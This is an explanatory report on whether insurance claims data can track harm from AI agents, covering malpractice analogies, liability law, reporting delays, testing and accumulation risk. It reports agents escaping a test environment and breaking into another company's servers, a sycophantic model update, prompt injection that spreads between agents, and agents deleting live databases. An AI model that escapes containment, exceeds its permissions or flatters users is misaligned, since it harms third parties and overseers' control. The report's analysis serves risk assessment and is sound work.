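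Researchers still argue over how many claims were groundless. The Doctors Company's *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate* notes that reviewers found no medical injury in 26 of the 51 New York claims. The company insures doctors against malpractice claims, so it benefits if people think claims are baseless. Baker (2005), in *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions*, concludes that the finding rests on a "small and precarious" base and that the same data could support the opposite view. With only 18 claims from Utah and Colorado, the 95% interval for the share without negligence runs from 56% to 92%. Medical records can also omit the mistake that led to the claim. *Harvard study: Malpractice cases not usually baseless* (2006) summarises a later review of malpractice claims, which also found groundless suits to be less common than critics suggest.

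Baker accepts that most victims of negligence never claim, and studies using other methods have confirmed this. This is the most important result for AI agents. Hospital patients often cannot tell whether their illness or a mistake made them worse, and people who receive a plausible but wrong answer from an agent are in much the same position. The comparison works less well for damage that anyone can see, such as a deleted database.

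Older patients and those on public insurance were also less likely to claim. Studdert and colleagues compared 109 negligently injured patients in Colorado who had not claimed with 256 people who had. The odds of not claiming were seven times as high for patients aged 75 or over as for those aged 18 to 44, and about 3.5 times as high for patients on Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, as for the privately insured. One likely reason is that malpractice lawyers usually take a share of the award, which depends heavily on lost earnings, so they gain less from representing people who earn little. If the same happens with agents, a mistake in an agent that runs payroll for well-paid engineers will show up in claims long before the same mistake in an agent that handles welfare applications.

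### Why fewer mistakes may not mean fewer claims

Malpractice claims do carry some information about safety. Mello and Hemenway (2004), in *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem*, calculate that negligently injured patients are on average more than 20 times as likely to claim as other patients. The Utah and Colorado figures are consistent with this, as 4 of the 161 negligently injured patients claimed (2.5%), compared with 14 of the other 14,539 (about 0.1%).

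Patients who had not been negligently injured filed most of the claims because there were so many of them, even though each was very unlikely to file. A screening test for a rare disease produces mostly false alarms for the same reason. If the hospitals had halved their negligent injuries, the expected number of claims would have fallen only from 18 to about 16. Chance typically moves a count of 18 by about four in either direction, so nobody could have detected the improvement from claims. A firm that halves its agent's mistakes could likewise see almost no change in its claims if most claims come from customers who are unhappy for other reasons.

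Claims can also change a great deal while harm stays the same. In an invented example, a group of shops insured by the same company use agents to answer refund requests. Each year the agents handle 5 million requests and wrongly refuse 10,000 of them. In the first year, 20% of the wrongly refused customers realise the mistake and 5% of those demand compensation, which produces 100 claims. Then a television programme explains the error and a law firm starts advertising for clients. In the second year, 25% realise and 8% of those claim, which produces 200 claims.

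Before the third year, the insurer adds an AI exclusion to many of its policies. Customers claim as often as before, but the insurer now pays only 30% of the claims.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Customers who realise | 2,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Customers who claim | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Claims the insurer pays | 100 | 200 | 60 |
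| Paid claims per million requests | 20 | 40 | 12 |

Someone who looked only at paid claims would conclude that the agents became twice as dangerous and then improved by 70%. But if the agents had really become twice as dangerous in the third year, the insurer would have paid 120 claims. That is still fewer than in the second year, so the agents would have appeared to improve.

Counting every demand, paid or not, would correct the third year, provided the shops kept reporting claims they expected the insurer to reject. It would not correct the second year, because the extra demands were real. The hospital researchers' method would work better. Suppose the agents refused 500,000 requests a year in total, so that 2% of refusals were wrong. A reviewer who reread a random sample of 2,000 refusals each year would find about 40 wrong ones, give or take about six, however many customers had seen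 the television programme. If the share of wrong refusals doubled, the reviewer would find about 80. Agents usually leave a record of their messages and actions, so reviewing their work should be cheaper than reviewing a hospital's.

### How the law changes the count

Moffatt's claim for negligent misrepresentation succeeded because Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, the chatbot's answer was misleading, the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website.

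Where the law requires carelessness, claims data still leave out some harms. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care, and a customer with the same loss as Moffatt would then get nothing. Under strict liability both customers could recover their losses, so the same agent could have a higher claim rate in a country with that rule than in one that requires carelessness, just as Waymo's cars could have a higher rate in Munich than in Phoenix.

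Courts in the United States, Britain and Canada also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, meaning losses that do not result from injury or property damage. Misrepresentation is one of the exceptions, and a customer can often sue under a contract instead, but outsiders have fewer options. Suppose a warehouse's agent cancels the wrong deliveries and a haulage company's drivers sit idle all day. If the haulage company's contract is with a different firm, it may have no claim against the warehouse. Most of the damage that office agents can do is financial, so this restriction could keep more harm out of claims data than any insurance exclusion.

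Vendors' contracts usually cap what they owe, so most successful claims stay in the deployer's record. The model provider's record then shows few claims, although one flaw in its model may have harmed the customers of many deployers. Air Canada also tried to rely on the terms of its contract with Moffatt, but failed because it never gave the tribunal a copy. A company that did so might have won on that point.

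The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will change several of these rules for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, and a chart by the privacy association IAPP (2024) lists AI systems and software that runs online among the products covered. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defects, and a company that sells an agent under its own name counts as a manufacturer even if someone else built it.

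The directive also makes it easier to trace a harm to its cause. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which for an agent might include its activity logs. If the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company can show otherwise. The same presumption applies when a claimant shows that a defect is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove because the technology is complex. Companies cannot contract out of this liability.

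However, the directive covers individuals only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. A consumer injured by following an agent's dangerous instructions for mixing cleaning products can claim for the injury and lost earnings, but a consumer whose savings an agent sends to the wrong account cannot claim for the loss under the directive. Neither Moffatt's overpaid fare nor PocketOS's deleted business data would qualify, though victims keep any rights they have under national law.

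European claims for injuries caused by software may therefore rise from 2027 without agents becoming more dangerous. The rise should be gradual, because the old rules still apply to products already on the market. European claims for financial losses will still depend on national law. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules, while the centre-right argued that the existing AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

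### Which agent harms would claims record?

Claims should best record the harm an agent causes when the loss is large, visible and easy to connect with one company. They are a poor record of small or hidden losses, even when many people suffer them.

| Harm | Would it become an insurance claim? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a customer's live database | Usually | The customer notices at once and knows whom to blame |
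| A consumer agent's advice causes a serious injury | Sometimes, after a delay | The loss is large, but the victim has to prove the cause |
| A chatbot promises a refund that does not exist | Seldom | The sum is usually below the deductible |
| A shopping agent costs 100,000 people $8 each | Rarely | No single customer has a reason to claim |
| A hiring agent rejects suitable applicants | Rarely | Applicants cannot see why they failed |
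| Agents fill a website with false reviews | Almost never | The harm has no identifiable victim |

The first row shows why claims may be enough for insurers to set prices but not for regulators to judge safety. An insurer only needs to predict what it will have to pay. If 100,000 people each lose $8 and nobody claims, the insurer's prices are correct even though the harm totals $800,000.

Class actions can bring some small losses into claims data, but they combine many harms into one lawsuit. If the 100,000 customers sue together, an insurer may count a single claim for $800,000. Claim frequency then barely changes and severity jumps, as if the agent had made one big mistake instead of 100,000 small ones.

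Governments can sue over harms to the public that no individual would pursue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which its agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that the suit alleges about 700 agents carried out 17,600 actions in two and a half days. Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it endangers the public at large. He wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them.

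The case is still open. OpenAI announced the break-in itself and does not deny it, but its spokesperson said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson also said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident.

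Even if California wins, the penalty would be a poor measure of the harm. The state is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). If a court treated each of the 17,600 actions as a violation, the penalty would be $44 million, whether the agents had done $10,000 of damage or $100 million. OpenAI's insurers might not pay it, because some jurisdictions do not allow insurance to cover regulatory fines. Ropes & Gray notes that insurers more commonly cover the cost of defending against such fines. If OpenAI's insurers covered only the defense, the insurance record of the incident could consist mostly of legal fees. Hugging Face's clean-up costs are the most direct measure of the damage, but they would become a liability claim only if Hugging Face demanded the money from OpenAI.

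## Can claims keep up with agents that change every few months?

A liability claim reaches the insurer some time after the harm, and the insurer learns its final cost later still. The delay matters little for vans, which change slowly, but a company may have replaced its AI agent's underlying model twice before the first claim involving the original model settles. Insurers are therefore looking at faster measures, such as tests and activity logs. These can reveal a change within days, but nobody has publicly shown how well they predict losses.

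### How late are claims?

The first delay is the time between the harm and the insurer hearing of it. People cannot claim over a data breach until they know about it. The hotel company Marriott suffered a breach in 2014 and reported it in 2018, according to *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022). Hackers attacked Change Healthcare, an American medical payments company, in February 2024. In PropertyCasualty360's *Third-party liability claims remain open long after cyber event* (2024), a cyber insurance specialist describes receiving the company's notice only in August.

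The worst harms may also take the longest to surface. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) found longer reporting delays for larger breaches than for smaller ones in several American states. Delays grew markedly after 2017, according to UNSW BusinessThink's summary of the research, *Data breach reporting crisis*.

Cyber insurers avoid part of this problem by selling claims-made policies, which let them count a year's claims soon after it ends. Ross (2025), in *Cyber ILS*, gives the example of a firm that buys a policy every January. Hackers steal its clients' data in 2022, the firm discovers the theft in 2024, and the clients sue that year. The 2024 policy pays if the firm tells its insurer that year or within any short grace period the insurer allows. Otherwise, no policy pays. If the 2024 policy pays, the insurer's 2024 count includes harm from 2022,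 so an insurer of AI agents could blame an agent's current version for the mistakes of a version the deployer retired two years earlier.

The second delay is between the report and the settlement. Three quarters of the cyber losses in the data Ross uses were policyholders' own costs, which insurers settle fairly quickly. Liability to others takes longer because it may go to court. *Cyber loss modeling needs update as ransomware trends fragment* (Araullo, 2025) reports that insurers' losses on cyber policies from 2018 and earlier were still changing in 2024, mostly because of claims that did not involve ransomware. A privacy lawsuit against Facebook began in 2015 and ended in 2021 with a $650 million settlement. Munich Re's *Navigating the rising tide of latent cyber insurance claims* (2024) warns that new court rulings can make such claims much more expensive years after the insurer first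 heard of them.

Professional liability insurance is similarly slow. A study comparing Utah and Colorado hospital records from 1992 with malpractice claims counted claims filed through 1996. Even Moffatt's small claim against Air Canada took fifteen months from the chatbot's answer to the tribunal's decision.

Trout and colleagues estimate that developing an AI agent, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months, compared with about ten years for a car. The table compares the delays with that eight-month cycle.

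| Example | Delay | Length | Eight-month cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Healthcare | From the attack to a notice | 6 months | Less than 1 |
| Air Canada's chatbot | From the wrong answer to the decision | 15 months | About 2 |
| Marriott | From the breach to the report | About 4 years | 6 |
| Facebook | From the lawsuit to the settlement | About 6 years | 9 |

The agent that caused the harm would still be in use in the first case but long gone in the last two. Trout and colleagues expect claims data to take "a year or more" to reach the people who set prices and safety standards, and by then many of its lessons will be out of date.

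### Would claims reveal a bad update?

Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 deployments of similar agents, which normally cause five claims a quarter, or one a year for every 100 deployments. An update then doubles the risk, and the insurer has to decide how many claims should prompt an investigation.

If claims arise independently, a quarter with five expected claims brings ten or more about 3% of the time, so an alarm set at ten would go off falsely about once in eight years. If an update doubles the risk, the insurer should expect ten claims a quarter, and the count reaches ten about 54% of the time. The insurer would therefore miss the doubling in nearly half of such quarters, even if every claim arrived immediately.

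Now suppose that only half the claims arrive within the quarter. The insurer expects 2.5 claims before the update and five after it. An alarm set at five claims would go off in 11% of normal quarters. If the insurer will accept false alarms in at most 5% of quarters, it has to set the alarm at six, which catches the bad update only 38% of the time.

| What the insurer counts | Expected claims before the update | Expected claims after | Alarm set at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the update |
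|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter, half the claims reported | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 4% | 38% |
| One quarter, all claims reported | 5 | 10 | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| Two quarters, all claims reported | 10 | 20 | 16 | 5% | 84% |
| One quarter, 8,000 deployments, all claims reported | 20 | 40 | 29 | 3% | 97% |

Waiting a second quarter helps a great deal, but by then six months of an eight-month cycle have passed. An insurer with four times as many deployments would not have to wait. Few insurers are likely to have 8,000 deployments of similar agents soon, and all 8,000 would have to receive the update at about the same time.

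These figures also depend on the insurer sorting claims by the date of the harm. If it counted every claim that arrived during the quarter, late claims for harm before the update would dilute the signal. It would expect 7.5 claims instead of five, and the alarm at ten would detect the update only 22% of the time.

### Can statistics make up for late reports?

Insurers have long had methods for estimating claims that have not yet been reported. The simplest divides the number of claims reported so far by the share usually reported by that point. If four claims have been reported by the end of the quarter, and half are normally reported by then, the estimate is eight in total.

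Without the correction, recent periods look safer than they were. In the 2022 study that cites Marriott, raw counts of cyber incidents fell in recent months, while the corrected counts rose. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) applies a more elaborate version of the correction to data breaches, but it excludes any incident that took more than a year to come to light, as Marriott's did.

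The method depends on stable delays. The comparison of American states found that reporting patterns had shifted in all of them, and it advises against using the standard version of the method for data breaches. Gallagher Re found that cyber claims settled faster from 2019 to 2021, when ransomware dominated, and more slowly in 2022 and 2023, possibly because criminals had begun threatening to leak data as well as locking it. A new version of an agent could also change the delay. If its mistakes are easier to notice, claims will arrive sooner, and the correction will overestimate the harm.

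The correction also adds no information. The insurer in the example can double its early count and be right on average, but it still has only a 38% chance of noticing the update, because the count is based on the same few claims.

### Tests as a stand-in for claims

At a panel reported by The Royal Gazette, Freddie Scarratt of Gallagher Re said insurers can either estimate frequency and severity from lawsuits or connect to clients' AI systems and stress-test them. Trout and colleagues recommend the second approach, and AIUC, Trout's employer, bases its insurance on it.

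Trout and colleagues distinguish several kinds of test. A benchmark gives every model the same questions, so scores are easy to compare, but they reveal little about one company's agent. A performance evaluation measures how often that agent fails at the work it will actually do. In red teaming, testers try to make the agent misbehave, for example by hiding instructions in a document it will read. Chaos testing introduces faults, such as false data from one agent in a group, to see whether the others spread them. Trout and colleagues suggest repeating performance evaluations or red teaming about every quarter and auditing all of a company's safeguards once a year.

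Their pricing formula shows where the results go:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Probability is the number of incidents per unit of use, estimated from performance evaluations until insurers have enough claims to calculate a frequency. Severity is estimated from the cost of past incidents and of similar mistakes by people, and red teaming helps show how bad the worst incidents could be. Exposure is ideally the agent's actual usage. The next three terms adjust the price for the agent's design and safeguards, its industry, and the chance that one fault affects many policyholders at once.

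Suppose a shop's agent handles a million refund requests a year, and a performance evaluation finds that it gets 0.2% of them wrong, which makes 2,000 mistakes. If one mistake in 100 leads to a claim and the average claim costs $500, the insurer should expect 20 claims costing $10,000 in total. Multiplying by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.2 for the industry and 1.25 for accumulation brings this to $12,000. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is about $13,300.

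The test supplies the 0.2% but not the share of mistakes that become claims, which only claims can show. The premium would be $1,330 if that share were one in 1,000, and $133,000 if it were one in ten. In the earlier refund example, the share doubled after a television programme, with no change in the shops' agents.

Tests are much better at detecting change. The day after an update, an evaluator can give the agent 10,000 simulated requests. The old version would get about 20 wrong, and a version twice as bad would get about 40 wrong. These numbers match the table's last row, so an alarm at 29 mistakes would catch the bad update 97% of the time. The result depends on how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones, who may be confused, angry or send a photograph of the wrong receipt.

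Red teaming gives a less reliable upper limit on losses than Trout and colleagues imply. Even if testers cannot make an agent pay a fraudulent invoice, a more patient attacker might. Trout and colleagues note that refusals that hold at the first attempt often weaken by the tenth. A limit built into the payment system is stronger evidence, because an agent that cannot send more than $500 at a time cannot lose $50,000 in one payment, whatever anyone persuades it to do.

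### What telemetry, logs and near misses add

Model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already hold much of the information an insurer would want. Trout and colleagues point to the model version a deployer uses, whether the deployer has switched off the provider's content filter, how often that filter blocks a request, and how often the agent takes high-impact actions such as payments. Model providers could share this data with insurers, much as cloud companies now share data on their customers' security with cyber insurers.

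The version number may be the most useful item on the list. With it, the insurer could see which day each of its 2,000 deployments changed, order a new test, and match later claims to the right version. Telemetry can also show that an agent's job has changed. If an agent insured for customer support starts giving financial advice, the provider may notice months before anyone complains.

Activity logs record what the agent did, including mistakes that hurt nobody. These near misses are useful because they outnumber claims. Suppose the 2,000 deployments also produce 100 mistaken payments a quarter that a person or a filter stops. If an update doubled that number, the insurer would almost certainly notice within three weeks.

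But near misses are harder to interpret than claims. Blocked payments might double because the agent got worse, because someone tightened the filter, or because the company used the agent more. They might fall only because employees had stopped checking. Underwriters therefore need to know how often people review the agent's work as well as how often they overrule it.

Getting the data is also difficult. Joerg Proeve, a consultant and former chief operating officer of a cyber insurance firm, explains why in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Policyholders fear that an insurer will use their internal records against them in a dispute over a claim. Insurers sometimes prefer not to look, because they may be liable if they find a weakness in a client's system and do nothing about it.

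### Turning a log into an expected loss

An insurer with access to logs still has to turn them into monetary estimates. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called trace-economic underwriting. A trace is the log of everything an agent did during one task.

The method first sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting. Fixed rules then score the action on five qualities: how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, how early in the task it came, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused any damage. The score for each action is:

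score = difficulty of undoing × weighted sum of the other four

Reading a file therefore scores zero, whatever its other qualities. The method combines the average score with the scores of the riskiest actions, so that one dangerous step counts for more than it would in a simple average. A standard S-shaped curve converts the result into a probability of failure. The method then multiplies this probability by the likely size of the loss for that customer, adjusted for the deductible, the policy limit, and how well the log would prove the cause.

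In the paper's example, a customer asks an agent to repair some date-handling code and then run a change on a live database. Six of the agent's ten actions only read files or data and score zero. Editing the code scores 0.08. Changing the live database without a trial run scores 0.62, and this step accounts for nearly all the risk. The formula gives a 22% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

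The answer is sensitive to small choices. The example gives extra weight to the single riskiest action, but the paper describes its loss model as using the average of the riskiest fifth. With ten actions, the riskiest fifth is two actions, and the same calculation then gives a 13% chance of failure and an expected loss of about $3,800.

To test the pricing, Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 tasks for four kinds of customer. One kind mostly looked things up and had an average of $2,000 at stake, while another ran financial operations and had $250,000 at stake. A single price for everyone was off from the true expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for the trace-based price.

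Much of that improvement follows from how the researchers built the test. They gave each simulated task a hidden probability of failure, then generated the log's risk scores from that probability with some noise added, so the method was recovering a number that the simulation had put there. A single price is also a weak baseline, since any underwriter would charge a bank more than a firm that only looks up documents. Xu and colleagues also tried prices based on the type of customer and task. These did better than the single price but worse than the trace-based one.

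The method did worse when Xu and colleagues scored 5,000 real logs from SWE-smith, a collection of coding-agent sessions. Given one failed session and one successful one, it ranked the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A neural network trained on the raw sequence of actions did so 68% of the time. Xu and colleagues prefer their own score because a claims adjuster can see the reasons behind it.

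They also asked experts to check the method's labels on 300 of the coding logs. A second reviewer accepted 295 without changes, but the reviewer was correcting existing labels, which makes agreement more likely than labeling the logs from scratch. In the reviewed sheet, the reasoning behind the loss is rated fully convincing in only 54% of cases and partly convincing in the rest.

The paper's other main result is a comparison, on 1,000 real coding logs, of rules for when a person or a restricted test environment should step in before a risky action. The measure was the average loss in the worst 5% of sessions. Stepping in only when the expected saving exceeded the cost cut this figure by 72%, to about $3,100, and affected 19% of sessions. A simpler rule, which stepped in for every deletion, database action or payment, left it at about $5,000 and affected 26%. Changing the price alone did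 not change the losses.

These 1,000 logs record real agent actions, but the researchers set every dollar loss using rules based on assumed asset values, because no public claims history for AI agents exists. They compared the scale of their assumptions with 31 public incidents, from the $812 that Air Canada paid to a projected $2.3 billion for the attack on Change Healthcare. That range is too wide to confirm the cost of any particular mistake. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and offer their results for comparing policies, not as prices. The ranking of the three intervention rules is therefore more credible than the 72%.

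The method also has to be recalibrated for each kind of work. In coding, failed sessions tend to contain more risky actions. In customer service, an agent may fail because a company policy stops it from acting, so a log with few risky actions can be a sign of failure. Xu and colleagues think only agents with a defined job and limited permissions can be priced this way.

### Do test scores predict losses?

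In June 2026 Gallagher Re published *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, a report on AI models that developers release only to selected partners. It argued more broadly that insurers cannot rely on benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict real-world loss", a phrase quoted in Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Some tests are also too easy to separate one model from another. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored about 98% on a well-known programming test, so an underwriter could learn little from that test about which coding agent was safer.

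Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, told Rosanes that insurers care about how models fail, how often, and whether many policyholders could suffer the same failure at once (*Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, 2026). In the most specific version of the objection, Proeve says that an underwriter needs a way to get from a test result to the frequency of losses, then to their size, and finally to a price, and that it has not seen anyone demonstrate one in public. Proeve adds that AIUC and the AI insurer Armilla both test agents and insure them, so their test results are not independent.

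Part of the objection is to benchmarks, which Trout and colleagues agree are too blunt to price a particular deployment. They recommend performance evaluations instead. According to *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026), Gallagher Re itself recommends realistic inputs, adversarial scenarios and continued monitoring as models change. AIUC proposes much the same. The two sides still disagree on whether realistic tests predict claims, and neither has published evidence on that.

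Insurers have sometimes priced new risks well without much loss data. Trout and colleagues point out that nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious accident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran. A later study found this roughly right, whereas a government report of the time had put the chance at one in 20,000. But the design of a nuclear reactor stays much the same for decades, so there was time to check the insurers' estimate.

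Cyber insurance is a closer comparison. In the early 2010s, security firms began scanning companies' defences from the outside, looking for weaknesses such as out-of-date software. For about a decade, insurers had little evidence on which of these measurements predicted claims. Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) compared scans of 62,000 companies with more than 1,000 of their claims. The fifth of companies with the worst scans were 3.17 times as likely to claim as the fifth with the best. Dropping the worst fifth would have cut the loss ratio by about 16%.

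This is good evidence that a fast technical measure can predict losses. However, the scans identified the worst 20% of companies but could hardly distinguish among the rest. Slow software updates were the best predictor of ransomware claims, while weak email settings were more useful for predicting email fraud. The ranking of predictors had also changed since the previous study two years earlier, with mobile app security becoming more important and office network security less so.

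In Proeve's view, scanning from the outside would not work as well for AI agents. An outsider can test how a public chatbot responds to trickery, but cannot see what an agent is allowed to do, which data it can reach, or who approves its payments. An equivalent study of agents would need each company's internal test results as well as its claims.

### What claims are still needed for

An insurer can use tests and logs to detect that an agent has changed, but it has to compare that data with claims to learn whether the change costs anyone money. This comparison requires far fewer claims than catching a bad update within a quarter, and the claims do not need to arrive quickly.

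Suppose the insurer ranks the same 2,000 deployments, which produce 20 claims a year, by test score, and the worse-scoring half has a true claim rate three times that of the better half. The insurer should then expect 15 claims a year from the worse half and five from the better half. If test scores were unrelated to claims, a split at least that lopsided in the same direction would occur only about 2% of the time. The insurer has a 62% chance of seeing such a split after one year. After two years and 40 claims, it has about a 90% chance of seeing a split that would be about as unlikely by chance (27 to 13 or wider).

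If the worse half had only 50% more claims, two years of data would usually not be enough to show the difference. The comparison would also have to include the cost of claims, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes might make more expensive ones.

The result will also go out of date. Cyber insurers found that their best predictors changed within two years, and agents change faster than office networks do. An insurer would have to repeat the comparison regularly and keep every version's test results after the deployer has switched to a newer one, because a claim filed in 2028 over a mistake made in 2026 has to be matched to the score the agent had when it made the mistake.

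## What happens when one fault hits many policyholders at once?

An insurer can cover losses that would ruin a single customer because few customers have a loss in any one year and everyone's premiums pay for those losses. This pooling depends on losses being independent, as when a kitchen fire in one restaurant does not start fires in others. AI agents may break this condition because thousands of companies run them on the same few models. Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders. Claims are a poor guide to this risk because losses can look steady for decades before a year that costs fifty times as much as any earlier one.

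### Why selling more policies stops helping

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployments of AI agents, and each has a 1% chance a year of causing a $100,000 loss. The insurer should expect 100 claims, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, the total will fall between about $8 million and $12 million in 95% of years. With a million such policies, the insurer could predict its costs to within about 2%.

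Now suppose many of the deployments share a model. Each year there is a 1% chance that a serious fault appears in it, and in such a year half of the 10,000 deployments claim. That costs $500 million. The insurer's expected yearly cost is:

0.99 × $10 million + 0.01 × $500 million = $14.9 million

Selling more policies no longer makes the cost predictable. If q is the yearly probability of the shared event, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches a fixed value as the number of policies grows:

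variance → q(1 − q) × (average loss in a shock year − average loss in a normal year)²

The average loss per policy is $1,000 in a normal year and $50,000 in a shock year, which has a 1% chance of happening. As the number of policies grows, the standard deviation of this average approaches √(0.01 × 0.99) × $49,000, or about $4,900, which is more than three times the expected loss of $1,490. Selling more policies cannot reduce it below that level. Xu and colleagues, who proposed pricing agents from their activity logs, give this result as a reason why such pricing is not enough by itself.

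| Policies sold | Standard deviation of the average loss, independent losses only | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $995 | $5,000 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $4,877 |
| 1,000,000 | $10 | $4,875 |

Adding policies spreads an insurer's risk when losses are independent, because good and bad luck cancel out. With the shared fault, each new policy mostly adds exposure to the same event.

An insurer that relies on past claims will probably misjudge the cost. The chance of ten years without the shared fault is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. An insurer that sets its premium from those years will expect to pay $10 million a year when the true expected cost is $14.9 million, so it will charge about a third too little. If the fault occurs once in the ten years, the average is $59 million a year, about four times the true expected cost.

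The usual check on a short claims record, the classical credibility rule, misses the risk of a shared fault. Ten years without one produce about 1,000 claims, and the rule gives that record a weight of 0.96 because full weight requires 1,082 claims. The rule assumes that claims arise independently, so it treats those ten years as almost complete evidence even though the record contains nothing about shared faults, which account for a third of the expected cost. By the rule of three, the insurer would need 300 years without a shared fault to be confident that the yearly chance of one is below 1%, but providers replace their models within months.

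The insurer must also be able to pay claims in the bad year. With $14.9 million in premiums, it needs access to another $485 million. If investors want an extra 8% a year for keeping that much money at risk, the capital would cost the insurer $39 million a year. The average premium would rise from about $1,500 to $5,400 before any other expenses, and most of that premium would pay for capital the insurer hardly ever uses.

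### What do AI agents have in common?

The example assumes that one fault leads to claims from half of the deployments. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the enterprise market for the models that agents run on, so one provider's mistake could affect a large share of all deployers. Half is still a severe assumption, because each provider offers several models, which tend to fail in different ways, and most agent developers keep another provider's model as a backup. If the fault reached only 10% of the deployments, it would cost $100 million, and an estimate based on ten clean years would understate the expected cost by 8%. Nobody systematically tracks which agents depend on which models, so an insurer cannot tell which share is realistic for its own customers.

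Backups help most when a model goes offline, because everyone notices. They do little when a model keeps running but gives plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch. Deliberate changes can also go wrong. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because many users found that it flattered them and could reinforce delusions.

Agents also share tools. Researchers found a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, that could have leaked sensitive customer records and affected every agent on the platform. Many agents connect to outside software through one standard, the Model Context Protocol, so a weakness in it could affect nearly all of them. Researchers have also shown that malicious instructions can copy themselves from one agent to another. Trout and colleagues know of no major loss from an attack on such a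 universal weakness, and they note that fast patching limits how long each one lasts.

A court can create a shared loss without any technical fault. If an appeal court rules that deployers are liable for a kind of mistake that the law used to excuse, the expected cost of that mistake rises at once for every deployer in the jurisdiction, whichever model they use. According to Trout and colleagues, unpredicted changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

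The least understood cause is agents affecting one another. Stock markets have crashed suddenly when trading programs reacted to each other's sales, and purchasing agents at many companies could cause a similar chain reaction without any one of them malfunctioning. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time. An insurer cannot reduce this risk by choosing careful customers, because each agent may pass every test when tested alone.

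### Two comparisons: CrowdStrike and a robotaxi fleet

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the insured losses at between $400 million and $1.5 billion and finds no sign that insurers raised their prices much afterwards. Insurers had also coped with NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that spread across many companies and cost them about $3 billion. Cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year. Both events are evidence that insurers can survive a shared digital failure, but Trout acknowledges that they did so partly by excluding or limiting cover for the worst scenarios.

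The CrowdStrike failure was also easy to notice because the computers stopped working. An agent with a faulty model could keep approving the wrong refunds for weeks, and the losses would grow until someone found the pattern.

A robotaxi fleet is more concentrated than the market for agents, since every car may run the same software. But its losses build up one crash at a time. At Waymo's mileage in early 2026 and its earlier claim rate, the fleet would have about one property damage claim every five days. If an update made such crashes ten times as likely, the fleet would have about 14 in the first week. At $5,000 each, they would cost $70,000, plus any injury costs. Waymo learns of its collisions quickly and can take its cars off the road.

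| | Faulty security update | Faulty robotaxi software | Faulty model behind many agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| How losses arrive | Almost all at once | One crash at a time | Possibly unnoticed, at many companies |
| Who can stop them | Each affected company, by repairing its computers | The fleet's operator | The model provider, once someone has noticed |
| Whose insurers pay | Those of many companies | Mainly the operator's | Those of many companies, under several kinds of policy |

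Withdrawing a faulty model stops new mistakes but does not reverse payments that agents have already made. The comparison with robotaxis is also less reassuring for cars that their owners insure separately, because claims from a software fault would be spread across many insurers, as they would with agents.

### Low limits and exclusions

Insurers' simplest protection is to limit how much cover they sell. Standalone AI policies cover at most about $50 million, and even OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Jia and colleagues expected this caution, since the size of the largest possible loss is one of the main obstacles to insuring generative AI.

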